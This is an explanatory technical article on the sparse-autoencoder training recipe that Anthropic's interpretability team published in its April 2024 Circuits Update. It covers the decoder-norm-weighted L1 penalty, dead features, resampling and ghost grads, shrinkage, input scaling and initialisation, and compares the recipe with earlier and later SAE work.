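# Anthropic's April 2024 Circuits Update and its recipe for training sparse autoencoders

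## What the April 2024 update is, and how sparse autoencoders were trained before it

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to split that activity into parts that a person can interpret. SAEs were central to the work of Anthropic's interpretability team in 2024. On 26 April, the team published the recipe it was then using to train them, as one of several notes in the April edition of *Circuits Updates* (2024).

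These updates are informal. The first, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023), opens with a preface, kept in later editions, in which the team asks readers to treat the contents like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting, not a mature paper. The series was still running in June 2026, according to RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, an automated relay of the site's feed. The caveat also applies to the training note. Tom Conerly, Adly Templeton, Trenton Bricken, Jonathan Marcus and Tom Henighan, who wrote it, had not tested every choice separately and expected that some were unnecessary. They also aimed only to lower the training loss, which they knew was not their ultimate goal.

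One of the other notes in the April edition works out scaling laws for SAEs, which describe how results improve with computing power and how best to use it. In another, Jack Lindsey sets single features to zero or doubles them, and finds preliminary signs that this affects the language model's predictions more than comparable random changes do. A third proposes "attribution dictionary learning", which would train features to be sparse in their effects on the output as well as in their activity. The rest include a method for isolating paths of a given length through a transformer, an announcement of a new working group on more interpretable architectures, an essay on the caloric theory of heat as an example of a wrong but useful theory, and a review of other groups' papers. The edition also has a hiring notice, which puts the team at 17 people in a field with perhaps 50 full-time positions.

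### What an SAE does

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At any one place in the network, it holds a list of *n* numbers for each token, called the activation vector. In some places each number is the output of one neuron. Interpreting the vector neuron by neuron mostly fails, because a single neuron can respond to unrelated kinds of text. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. One likely cause is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in the space of activations. These directions overlap, but this does little harm as long as only a few concepts are present at once.

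If that picture is right, an activation vector **x** is approximately a weighted sum of directions:

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction of feature *i*, $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is how strongly the feature is active on this token, and $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant. Because there are more directions than dimensions, many sets of weights $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ give the same **x**. The problem is solvable only because nearly all the weights must be zero, and even then finding an exact solution is computationally intractable in general.

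An SAE is an approximate method that takes little compute. It has one hidden layer of *m* units, with *m* usually much larger than the input dimension *n*. The encoder computes each feature's activation as a weighted sum of the input plus a bias, and sets negative results to zero (a ReLU). The decoder multiplies each activation by that feature's direction, a column of the decoder matrix, and sums the results. Bricken and colleagues preferred this to more powerful classical algorithms partly because it scales to billions of vectors. They also worried that a stronger method might extract features that the language model itself cannot access.

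One of their features activates on Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active and 98% of the tokens on which its activation is above 5. No single neuron does the same. In SAE work, "feature" usually just means a hidden unit and its direction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, reserves the word for a structure that both predicts a concept and causally affects its expression in the model. By that definition, a hidden unit is only a candidate feature until someone has intervened on it.

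### What training has to balance

Reconstruction error is the squared distance between the activation vector and the SAE's reconstruction of it. Minimising it alone would lead the SAE to use many features on every token. The natural measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of features active on a token, but L0 changes in jumps, so it gives no gradient to train on. SAE training in this period therefore penalised L1, the sum of the feature activations, multiplied by a sparsity coefficient λ.

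The L1 penalty has a side effect called shrinkage. Suppose a single feature's direction has length 1 and accurate reconstruction requires an activation of *a*. Training chooses the activation *f* that minimises $(a-f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is $f = a - \lambda/2$, or zero if *a* is smaller than λ/2. The penalty therefore sets weak activations to zero but also reduces strong ones that should stay unchanged. In the February 2024 edition of *Circuits Updates*, Anthropic's team blamed shrinkage for at least part of the model performance that its SAEs failed to recover. The team had tried a penalty based on the tanh function, which levels off for strong activations. This improved the trade-off between L0 and recovered performance, often by a wide margin, but some features now fired on more than 10% of tokens and the dictionaries became much harder to interpret, so the team put the idea aside.

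The other persistent problem is dead features, which never activate over a long sample. They use as much computation as live features but contribute nothing. A feature whose input to the ReLU is always negative outputs zero and receives no gradient through the encoder, so ordinary training can't directly revive it.

### The October 2023 recipe

Bricken and colleagues worked with a transformer (the standard language-model architecture) of a single layer, and trained SAEs on the 512 neurons of its MLP, the part of the layer that is made of ordinary neurons. The SAEs had between 512 and 131,072 features. For training data they ran the transformer on 40 million passages from the Pile, a public text collection, took the activation vectors of 250 tokens from each, and shuffled the resulting 10 billion vectors. The SAE computed

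$$\mathbf{f} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_d)+\mathbf{b}_e\big), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_d\,\mathbf{f}+\mathbf{b}_d$$

and minimised reconstruction error plus λ times the L1 norm of **f**. They averaged the squared error over the entries of the vector but summed the L1 term, so their values of λ (0.004 in one of the largest runs) do not carry over to a loss that sums both.

The SAE subtracts the bias $\mathbf{b}_d$ from the input, as a "pre-encoder bias", and adds it back at the end. This bias is initialised to the geometric median of the data, the point with the smallest total distance to all the activation vectors. In toy problems with a known answer, SAEs without this term failed to find the right number of features. The weights start from PyTorch's default Kaiming uniform initialisation, which draws random values on a scale set by the number of inputs. The encoder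 and decoder are separate matrices because the trained encoder directions tilted away from one another where the presence of one feature might otherwise activate a similar one.

Every decoder column has length 1 throughout training. Without a constraint like this, an SAE could make the L1 penalty negligible by shrinking all its activations and lengthening its decoder columns to compensate. The first implementation reset the columns to length 1 after each step. This discarded part of each update, but Adam, the optimiser, adjusted its step sizes as though the whole update had taken effect. Bricken and colleagues instead removed the part of the gradient parallel to each column before the step, so that the gradient changed only the column's direction. This slightly reduced the loss.

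Training ran for 1 million steps with batches of 8,192 vectors, a little over 8 billion in total, without repeating any. Lower learning rates did better given enough steps, and reducing the rate over the course of a run brought no further benefit. To deal with dead features, the recipe resampled them:

1. At steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000, find the features that have not activated in the previous 12,500 steps.
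2. Compute the SAE's loss on 819,200 random inputs.
3. Give each input a probability of selection proportional to the square of its loss.
4. For each dead feature, draw one input by these probabilities, scale it to length 1 and make it the feature's new decoder column.
5. Use the same vector for the encoder, scaled to 0.2 times the average encoder length of the live features, and set the encoder bias to zero.
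6. Reset Adam's stored statistics for everything that has changed.

The new features start out pointing toward the inputs the SAE currently reconstructs worst, and are weak enough not to disturb the other features. All four rounds happen in the first tenth of training, so a feature that dies later stays dead unless it recovers by itself.

Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that they support these choices with intuition and anecdote rather than rigorous ablations, and resampling still caused sudden spikes in the loss. Outsiders' experience gives resampling some support. *my best guess at the important tricks for training 1l saes* compared it with plain reinitialisation on several SAEs of about 131,000 features and reported that plain reinitialisation recovered much less of the language model's performance. *Some open-source dictionaries and dictionary learning infrastructure* adopted most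 of the recipe, including what it calls Anthropic's "wacky scheme" for resampling, but added a brief learning-rate warm-up because Adam otherwise killed too many features in the first few steps.

### What went wrong in wide SAEs

The recipe worked well enough with a moderate number of features. With 4,096, replacing the real activations with the SAE's output preserved 79% of the MLP's contribution to prediction. Anthropic later wrote that with large numbers of features, the same setup often gave higher loss, many dead features, or many nearly identical ones.

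A count of dead features understates the problem. Bricken and colleagues measured each feature's density, the fraction of tokens on which it activates, and plotted the densities on a logarithmic scale. Many of the plots had two humps. In one run, the higher-density hump was around 1 in 100,000 tokens and the lower-density hump around 1 in 10 million. Almost all the features in the higher-density hump were interpretable, but almost none were in the lower one, which they named the ultralow-density cluster. With longer training, more of the features in this cluster died, which suggests that they were already dying. In very wide SAEs, most features ended up in this cluster.

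Neel Nanda, an outside researcher, replicated the work and found that more than half of his features fell into the cluster. Their encoder directions were almost all the same, even across runs with different random seeds, but their decoder directions had nothing in common. On one input, 95% of these features fired together.

The February 2024 edition offers an explanation based on the pre-encoder bias. Some of the transformer's neurons are only weakly active across the whole dataset. After the SAE subtracts $\mathbf{b}_d$, the encoder's input for each of these neurons is a nearly constant, non-zero number, so a weight of the opposite sign acts like a negative bias. Whenever a feature that has never learned a useful decoder direction fires, the gradient pushes its activation down. This lowers its actual bias, builds up those opposing weights, and shrinks its other weights towards zero. Every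 such feature drifts towards the same encoder direction because the constants are the same for all of them, while nothing aligns their decoders. On this account, the shared direction carries no information about language, and the cluster is a by-product of the L1 penalty, which suppresses features before they have learned to represent anything. The team said it had confirmed some implications of this explanation on larger models.

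More recent work locates a different cause in the activations themselves. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, define γ as the length of the mean activation vector divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations. When γ is large, the constant part of the input decides whether a freshly initialised feature fires, whatever the token. They derive the share of features that no input can activate at the start of training as

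$$P(\text{dead}) = \Phi(-C/\gamma)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and *C* is about 4.26 for a sample of 100,000 vectors. At γ = 1 this is about 1 in 100,000. At γ = 15, roughly the value for the protein-structure model AlphaFold3, it is 39%. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, γ and the measured rate of this kind of death had a rank correlation of 0.82. Subtracting the mean from the data beforehand removes the effect, whereas methods that revive features during training did little in the worst cases.

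This probably isn't the main reason for Anthropic's dead features. The formula doesn't include the number of features, but Anthropic saw more of them die in wider SAEs. Simon and colleagues could also train SAEs without dead features on every language model they tried. And the October recipe began by subtracting the geometric median, which should have removed most of a constant offset from the start of training. So the L1 explanation still seems better for wide SAEs on language models, though nobody seems to have compared the two in that setting.

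Dead features still occur. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports that about 20% of features are dead in standard ReLU SAEs with only some 4,000 features. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) found that features it had counted as dead in two newer designs still fired occasionally, but too rarely for the test to detect. Bricken and colleagues saw something similar in 2023.

### The fixes of early 2024

By January 2024 more than half the features in Anthropic's very large SAEs could be dead even with resampling. The January edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) proposed a replacement, "ghost grads", which gives dead features an artificial gradient at every step. The method takes the residual $\mathbf{r} = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}$, the part of the input that the SAE has failed to reconstruct. It then runs the SAE a second time with only the dead features, here those inactive for 2 million tokens,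 and with an exponential function in place of the ReLU. Calling the output of that second pass **g**, the method adds to the loss

$$c\,\lVert \mathbf{r} - s\,\mathbf{g} \rVert^2$$

The factor *s* scales **g** to half the length of the residual, and *c* makes the whole term equal in size to the ordinary reconstruction loss. Both are treated as constants when computing the gradient. The exponential and its slope are always positive, so even a feature far below its threshold receives a gradient. Since the scaled output is shorter than the residual it has to match, this gradient tends to push dead features towards activating.

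SAEs trained with ghost grads had very few dead features, often none, and performed as well as or better than resampled SAEs with the same number of live features. Ghost grads roughly doubled the computation, but half the features in a large SAE would otherwise be dead, so training a smaller one with ghost grads was often a better use of compute.

A month later the team qualified this. A bug in its code had marked every feature as dead at the start of training, and fixing it made the loss worse. Ghost grads were still a big improvement on one-layer models, but first experiments on larger ones showed little difference, and the team did not claim to understand when or why the method helped. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, in a progress update modelled on Anthropic's, found that the original version did worse than resampling but became competitive when they multiplied the extra term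 by the fraction of features that were dead. This is probably because *c* fixes the total size of the term, so without the scaling a single dead feature would receive a push that thousands should have shared. The DeepMind team still saw no compelling reason to switch from resampling. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) used the same broad idea in AuxK, an auxiliary loss that also trains dead features on the leftover error.

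On 21 March, the team withdrew its recommendation. It wrote in the March edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that several earlier interventions no longer brought meaningful improvements because other changes, including bug fixes, had superseded them. According to notices on the January and February pages, the team had changed its views on ghost grads, pruning and a setting of the Adam optimiser. It promised to publish the new changes after vetting them further.

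It did so five weeks later. The April recipe uses neither resampling nor ghost grads, on the grounds that fewer than 1% of features are dead at the end of training. A feature counts as dead if it is inactive for 10 million activation vectors. The October test required about 100 million (12,500 steps of 8,192), so the April test would, if anything, count more features as dead.

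## The loss, the decoder norms and the scaling of inputs

Without resampling or ghost grads, the April recipe is an ordinary training loop with a modified loss. The encoder and decoder are

$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{b}_e), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_d\,\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})+\mathbf{b}_d$$

and training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{\mathbf{x}\in X}\Big(\lVert\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert_2^2+\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\lVert W_{d,i}\rVert_2\Big)$$

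Here *X* is the dataset and |*X*| is the number of activation vectors in it. Each vector **x** has *n* entries, and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is its reconstruction. The encoder matrix $W_e$ has *m* rows of *n* weights, one row per feature, and $\mathbf{b}_e$ holds one bias per feature. The decoder matrix $W_d$ has *m* columns of *n* entries. Column $W_{d,i}$ is feature *i*'s direction in the reconstruction, and its length $\lVert W_{d,i}\rVert_2$ is the decoder norm. The vector $\mathbf{b}_d$ is a constant added to every reconstruction. The activation of feature *i* is $f_i(\mathbf{x})$, and λ is the sparsity coefficient.

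In the October 2023 version, the encoder subtracted $\mathbf{b}_d$ from its input, every decoder column had length 1, and the penalty was the sum of the activations. In the April 2024 version, the columns can have any length, and the penalty multiplies each activation by the length of its column. Anthropic believed this was its most important change. The squared error is also now a sum over the *n* entries instead of an average, so an October λ has to be multiplied by *n* to be comparable with an April one. For 512 neurons, an October λ of 0.004 becomes about 2, ignoring any difference in the scale of the inputs.

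### The loophole in a plain L1 penalty

Suppose a feature has the decoder column (3, 4), which has length 5, and an activation of 0.4. It adds (1.2, 1.6) to the reconstruction. Now divide the activation by *c* = 10 and multiply the column by 10:

| | Activation | Column | Decoder norm | Added to the reconstruction | Plain L1 penalty | New penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.4 | (3, 4) | 5 | (1.2, 1.6) | 0.4 | 2 |
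| After | 0.04 | (30, 40) | 50 | (1.2, 1.6) | 0.04 | 2 |

The reconstruction is the same and the feature is active on the same tokens, but the plain penalty has fallen by nine tenths. A larger *c* would reduce it further, and training could do the same to every feature at once. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), which applied the April recipe to the production model Claude 3 Sonnet, describes this as "cheating" the L1 penalty.

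The loophole isn't specific to L1. *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (2025) shows that rescaling defeats any smooth penalty whose minimum is at zero, unless something restricts the decoder. The paper's remedy is to penalize the size of the decoder weights as well. TopK SAEs avoid the problem because they keep only the *k* largest activations on each token and need no penalty on activation size. Constraining their decoder norms is therefore optional, as *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* points out.

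The April penalty closes the loophole because $f_i\lVert W_{d,i}\rVert_2$ is the length of the vector that feature *i* adds to the reconstruction. In the example, this vector is (1.2, 1.6), and its length is 2 however it is split between activation and column. When all columns have length 1, the new penalty equals the old one. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024), a Google DeepMind paper, calls it the "reparameterisation-invariant L1" penalty because it gives the same value for every way of writing down the same SAE.

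### Folding, and why the optimum does not change

With free decoder norms, the raw activation $f_i$ means little by itself. The meaningful strength of a feature is $f_i\lVert W_{d,i}\rVert_2$, which Templeton and colleagues simply call the feature activation. To make analysis easier, Anthropic converts each trained SAE into an equivalent one with columns of length 1. Writing $N_i$ for the decoder norm of feature *i*, $W_{e,i}$ for its row of the encoder and $b_{e,i}$ for its encoder bias, the conversion is

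$$W_{e,i}' = N_i\,W_{e,i}, \qquad b_{e,i}' = N_i\,b_{e,i}, \qquad W_{d,i}' = \frac{W_{d,i}}{N_i}, \qquad \mathbf{b}_d' = \mathbf{b}_d$$

This works because ReLU(*cz*) = *c* ReLU(*z*) for any positive *c*: multiplying a number by a positive constant does not change its sign. The new activation is therefore

$$f_i' = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(N_i(W_{e,i}\cdot\mathbf{x}+b_{e,i})\big) = N_i f_i$$

and the feature adds $f_i'W_{d,i}' = N_i f_i\,W_{d,i}/N_i = f_i W_{d,i}$ to the reconstruction, exactly as before. In the example, the encoder row and bias grow fivefold, the activation rises from 0.4 to 2, and the column becomes (0.6, 0.8). (A column of length zero cannot be divided by its length, but such a feature contributes nothing. One can set its encoder row and bias to zero and give it any column of length 1.)

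The penalty is also unchanged, since $f_i'\times 1 = f_i N_i$. So any SAE with free decoder norms can be rescaled to have unit norms without changing its loss. Conversely, any unit-norm SAE is allowed in the April setup, where its loss is the same as under plain L1. For the same data and λ, the two methods therefore have the same lowest possible loss.

Dropping the pre-encoder bias also costs nothing in principle. Expanding the October encoder gives

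$$W_e(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_d)+\mathbf{b}_e = W_e\mathbf{x}+(\mathbf{b}_e-W_e\mathbf{b}_d)$$

so an April encoder with the bias $\mathbf{b}_e-W_e\mathbf{b}_d$ computes the same activations, and adding $W_e\mathbf{b}_d$ back reverses the conversion. When Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested the pre-encoder bias in their JumpReLU SAEs, a design that sets activations below a learned threshold to zero, it made either no difference or a small improvement, depending on the model and the place in it. The possible advantage lies early in training. An October encoder started with roughly centred inputs, whereas an April encoder has to learn to cancel any constant offset through its own bias.

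The argument holds only if the loss depends solely on what the SAE computes. Weight decay would break it, because weight decay penalises large weights and folding changes the sizes of the weights. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) adds such a penalty to SAE training and notes that, with unit-norm columns, the decoder's part of the penalty is constant, so only the encoder's part has any effect. The April recipe has no weight decay, so the equivalence holds.

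What can differ is the path of training. The loss is not convex, and gradient descent from two different starting points, or with two different sets of weights for the same function, can end in different places. Write **r** for the residual $\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ and $\mathbf{u}_i$ for column *i* scaled to length 1. On a token where feature *i* is active, the gradient that reaches its encoder is

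$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial f_i} = N_i\,(\lambda-2\,\mathbf{u}_i\cdot\mathbf{r})$$

The bracket is the same under both methods, but the factor $N_i$ is always 1 under the old one. Under the new one, a feature whose column starts with length 0.1 receives a tenth of the gradient, including a tenth of the sparsity penalty's push towards zero. It can also become stronger by lengthening its column, which the unit-norm constraint forbids. But Adam divides its steps by the typical size of recent gradients, which cancels much of this constant factor. It is therefore hard to predict from the equations which method is better. Neither version of the penalty directly revives dead features.

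### Whether the new penalty helps

Anthropic changed the penalty, the initialisation, the schedule for λ and several other settings together, so its evidence is for the recipe as a whole. Its belief that the penalty is important may come from experience with many runs, but the update contains no comparison that isolates the penalty's effect.

The closest work to such a comparison comes from Google DeepMind and used a different kind of SAE. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Gated SAE, in which one part of the encoder determines whether each feature is active and another estimates how strong it is. The L1 penalty applies only to the first part. The original version kept decoder columns at length 1 and used resampling.

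On LessWrong, a reader who had found that training was slightly faster without the unit-norm constraint asked whether it could be removed. Rajamanoharan replied that with Anthropic's penalty in place of L1, Gated SAEs needed neither the constraint nor resampling, but the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction seemed slightly worse than with the original loss. He added that this difference held only when both versions had the other April improvements, especially the new encoder initialisation and the gradual increase in λ. This suggests that any gain in the trade-off comes from those other changes, and that the benefit of the penalty is a simpler training loop.

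The substitution also needed some care because a Gated SAE has an auxiliary loss, which trains the first part of the encoder to reconstruct the input using a frozen copy of the decoder. Rajamanoharan found that one should either unfreeze the decoder in this loss or also freeze the decoder norms in the penalty, and that freezing only one was definitely worse. That mismatch probably reopens the old loophole in a new form, where the penalty keeps shortening the decoder columns and the separate magnitude estimates grow to compensate.

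*Jumping Ahead*, published in July 2024, compares the two kinds of Gated SAE more fully. Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained both, with about 131,000 features, on three layers of Google's Gemma 2 9B. Both started with the encoder equal to the transposed decoder and increased λ gradually, so the comparison is again close to like for like. The two had a similar trade-off between L0 and reconstruction quality. But around 40% of the original version's features were dead at layer 20 despite resampling, while the version with the new penalty did not need resampling to avoid dead features.

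That supports Anthropic's choice better than the trade-off curves alone, since dead features were the main problem the recipe had to solve, but it is not conclusive. The new version also unfroze the decoder in the auxiliary loss, so the penalty may not account for all of the improvement, and plain ReLU SAEs may behave differently from gated ones. The penalty also doesn't prevent dead features in general. Templeton and colleagues used it and still had many in their widest SAEs.

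Results from other SAE designs give some idea of how much the path matters. For TopK SAEs, where the decoder norms also don't affect what the SAE can compute, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* reports that resetting the columns to length 1 after each step slightly improves reconstruction. For JumpReLU SAEs, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found no change in the trade-off when they removed the constraint on the norms, though they had not fully explored the consequences. These results suggest that free norms have a small effect on reconstruction, which varies with the design.

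### Shrinkage remains

The new penalty closes the loophole but doesn't prevent shrinkage. If *a* is the true strength of an isolated feature and $s = f\lVert W_d\rVert_2$ is the strength at which the SAE reconstructs it, the loss is $(a-s)^2+\lambda s$. Its derivative, $-2(a-s)+\lambda$, is zero at *s* = *a* − λ/2, which is the same shrinkage as under plain L1, whatever the length of the decoder column. At λ = 5, the SAE reconstructs a feature of strength 10 as 7.5, because the loss is then 43.75 (37.5 from the penalty and 6.25 from squared error), compared with 50 for exact reconstruction. It reconstructs a feature of strength 3 as 0.5, and any feature weaker than 2.5 as zero. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) proves that this solution is unique and that it applies to each coordinate separately when there are several.

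The SAE subtracts the same amount from strong and weak features, which distorts their relative strengths. For example, subtracting 2.5 turns strengths of 10 and 5 into 7.5 and 2.5 and raises their ratio from two to three.

In *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, Wright and Sharkey (2024) trained unit-norm L1 SAEs on the small language model Pythia-70m. In all but the last layer, the reconstructions were on average less than 90% as long as the inputs. Some of this shortfall would occur without any sparsity penalty, because the best imperfect reconstruction of a vector is usually shorter than the vector. But when Wright and Sharkey froze the encoder and trained the decoder further without the penalty, the squared error fell by about 9%, and the damage to the language model's predictions, measured by perplexity, fell by 24%. Weak features needed the largest proportional corrections, as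 the formula predicts, but the size of the correction also depended on how often a feature was active, which the formula does not predict.

More recent evidence supports the same conclusion. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) keeps the set of active features on each input fixed and recalculates only their strengths to minimise reconstruction error. For an L1 SAE, this closes 91% of the reconstruction gap and raises the strengths by nearly a quarter on average, while the average strength in a TopK SAE stays the same. The correction is much larger than Wright and Sharkey's partly because the strengths are recalculated separately for each input, whereas their fine-tuning had to find one decoder for all inputs.

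Anthropic listed shrinkage as something still to improve and thought that fine-tuning like Wright and Sharkey's might help, but its recipe included no fine-tuning. Correcting feature strengths after training may not be enough, because Rajamanoharan and colleagues argue in the Gated SAE paper that training with an L1 penalty can also lead to worse encoder and decoder directions. They found that a rescaled SAE did not perform as well as a gated one.

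### Scaling the inputs

The shrinkage, λ/2, is an absolute length, so its effect depends on the length of the activation vectors, which varies between models and between layers of one model. *Normalizing Sparse Autoencoders* describes SAEs trained on several layers at once without input scaling, whose L0 ranged from about 10 in some layers to about 100 in others.

The April recipe therefore multiplies the whole dataset by one constant *k*, chosen so that the mean length of an activation vector is $\sqrt{n}$:

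$$k = \frac{\sqrt{n}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\mathbf{x}\rVert_2}$$

After this scaling, a typical entry of the vector is about 1 in size. The relative lengths of the vectors stay the same, whereas scaling each vector separately would change them.

To see what this does to λ, take an SAE that reconstructs the original vectors and multiply its inputs and outputs by *k*. The squared error grows by $k^2$ but the penalty only by *k*. Writing *E* for the original squared error and *P* for the original penalty before multiplication by λ, the loss on the scaled data is

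$$k^2E+\lambda kP = k^2\Big(E+\frac{\lambda}{k}P\Big)$$

The factor outside the bracket does not affect where the minimum is, so training on scaled data with λ is equivalent to training on the original data with λ/*k*. If *n* = 4,096 and the mean length is 100, then *k* = 64/100 = 0.64, and Anthropic's default λ of 5 is equivalent to 5/0.64 ≈ 7.8 on the original data. An isolated feature loses 2.5 units of strength in the scaled data, or about 3.9 in the original.

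A value of λ is therefore close to meaningless without its scaling rule. *Jumping Ahead* scales its data to a mean squared length of 1. For an L1 penalty under that rule, the equivalent of λ = 5 at *n* = 4,096 would be 5/64, or about 0.08. The sample run in *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, from the documentation of the widely used open-source library SAELens, sets the L1 coefficient to 5 and turns on average-norm scaling.

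Templeton and colleagues state the rule slightly differently, requiring the mean *squared* length to equal *n*. The two versions agree exactly only if all vectors have the same length. If half the vectors have length 50 and half have length 150, the mean is 100 but the root mean square is about 112. Using the latter lowers *k* from 0.64 to 0.57, so λ = 5 corresponds to 8.7 in raw units instead of 7.8. When lengths vary by only a tenth or so, the difference is about half a percent.

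The scaling rule only approximately achieves Anthropic's aim of making a given λ mean the same thing for transformers of different sizes. If every vector were the sum of 64 equally strong features at right angles to one another, each feature would have a strength of $\sqrt{n/64}$ after scaling, which is 8 when *n* = 4,096 but only 2.8 when *n* = 512. At λ = 5, the penalty would shrink the first to 5.5 and the second almost to zero. Feature strengths stay constant across models only if the number of active features grows in proportion to *n*. A large constant offset also matters because it counts towards the length of the vectors, even though $\mathbf{b}_d$ can reconstruct it without any penalty. The part that varies between tokens is then smaller after scaling, so the same λ suppresses it more.

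After training, the scaling can be folded into the weights, so that the SAE accepts and returns activation vectors in their original units. For an SAE trained on *k***x**, this means

$$W_e \rightarrow k\,W_e, \qquad \mathbf{b}_e \rightarrow \mathbf{b}_e, \qquad W_d \rightarrow \frac{W_d}{k}, \qquad \mathbf{b}_d \rightarrow \frac{\mathbf{b}_d}{k}$$

The encoder now multiplies its input by *k* and the decoder divides its output by *k*, while the feature activations stay the same. Decoder columns that had length 1 now have length 1/*k*. Folding the norms again multiplies the encoder weights and biases by 1/*k* and restores the columns to length 1. For a unit-norm SAE, the two steps together leave the weight matrices unchanged and divide both bias vectors by *k*. With *k* = 0.64, a feature activation of 2 on the scaled data becomes 2/0.64 ≈ 3.1 in the language model's units.

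*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) follows much the same procedure, folding in a mean and standard deviation before normalising the decoder. The units matter most when researchers intervene on a feature by adding a multiple of its direction to the model's activations. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) warns that a coefficient of 1 may not be an equally strong intervention in two SAEs, so comparisons should record both the input scaling and the decoder norms.

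## Running the training and judging the result

Besides the loss and the input scaling, the April recipe specifies the initial weights and a schedule for one training run. Anthropic explained only a few of these settings, but its other notes and later experiments elsewhere suggest reasons for some of the rest.

### The settings in order

Anthropic first shuffles and scales the activation vectors. Shuffling ensures that each batch mixes tokens from many documents. Both bias vectors start at zero. Each decoder column gets a random direction and a fixed length between 0.05 and 1. Anthropic admits to choosing this length in "an unprincipled way" and suggests 0.1 for most cases. The encoder starts as the transpose of the decoder, so each feature initially detects the same direction that it writes, but the two matrices can diverge during training.

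Starting with matched encoder and decoder directions probably matters a good deal. If a feature's two directions are unrelated, it fires on inputs that its decoder direction doesn't help reconstruct, and training begins by suppressing it. OpenAI's researchers had the same idea at about the same time. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, they report that this initialization substantially lowered the reconstruction error of TopK SAEs with about 131,000 features. Together with their AuxK loss, it also accounted for most of their reduction in dead features.

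The optimiser is Adam with its usual averaging constants (0.9 and 0.999) and no weight decay. The learning rate stays at 5 × 10⁻⁵ for the first 160,000 of 200,000 steps, then falls linearly to zero. Batches hold 2,048 or 4,096 vectors, which Anthropic believed was below the critical batch size, beyond which larger batches no longer reduce the number of steps proportionately. If the norm of the gradient across all weights exceeds 1, the training code scales it down to 1. The sparsity coefficient λ rises linearly from zero to 5 over the first 10,000 steps.

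| Setting | October 2023 | April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder bias at the start | Geometric median of the data | Zero |
| Decoder columns | Length 1 throughout | Length about 0.1 at the start, then free |
| Encoder at the start | Separate random values | Transpose of the decoder |
| Learning rate | Chosen by a sweep, no decay | 5 × 10⁻⁵, decayed over the last 20% |
| Batch size | 8,192 | 2,048 or 4,096 |
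| Steps | 1,000,000 | 200,000 |
| Gradient clipping | None described | At length 1 |
| λ | Constant | Raised from 0 over the first 5% |
| Dead features | Four rounds of resampling | No intervention |

A default run of 200,000 steps at the larger batch size uses 819 million activation vectors, a tenth of the 8.2 billion used in 2023. A concept that occurs once in 10 million tokens then appears about 80 times in training instead of 800. Bricken and colleagues had found that more data made features subjectively sharper, so using less may make rare features worse. However, Anthropic adjusted both the default number of steps and the learning rate to the size of the run.

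The gradual rise in λ fits Anthropic's February 2024 explanation of why features die. If λ starts at zero, training has some time to move each feature toward a useful direction before the penalty on activity becomes large.

The case for decaying the learning rate is less clear. Bricken and colleagues tried it without benefit, and OpenAI's researchers found that it didn't consistently make their SAEs converge faster. They did notice, anecdotally, that the number of dead features fell when they decayed the rate in runs that stopped before converging. Anthropic also chose the length of its runs to fit a compute budget, so the decay may help its runs in the same way.

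### The starting weights in wide SAEs

Anthropic listed the initialisation first among the things that needed improvement, because the reconstruction error at the start of training grows with the number of features *m*. A short calculation shows why. Let every decoder column have length *c*, and write $\mathbf{u}_i$ for its direction. The encoder row is then also $c\,\mathbf{u}_i$, and with zero biases the first reconstruction is

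$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = c^2\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{u}_i\cdot\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{u}_i \approx \frac{mc^2}{2n}\,\mathbf{x}$$

For a random direction **u** in *n* dimensions, the average of $(\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{u}$ is $\mathbf{x}/n$. The ReLU keeps only the features that point towards **x**, which by symmetry contribute half of that average. Each feature therefore adds about $c^2\mathbf{x}/(2n)$, and all *m* features together add about $mc^2\mathbf{x}/(2n)$.

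With *c* = 0.1, *n* = 512 and 131,072 features, the SAE's reconstruction before training is about 1.3 times the input, and its squared error is less than a tenth of the input's squared length. The untrained SAE already reconstructs its input fairly well, but not sparsely, since half its features are active on every token. With a million features, the reconstruction is about 10 times the input, and its squared error is about 85 times what the SAE would get by outputting zero.

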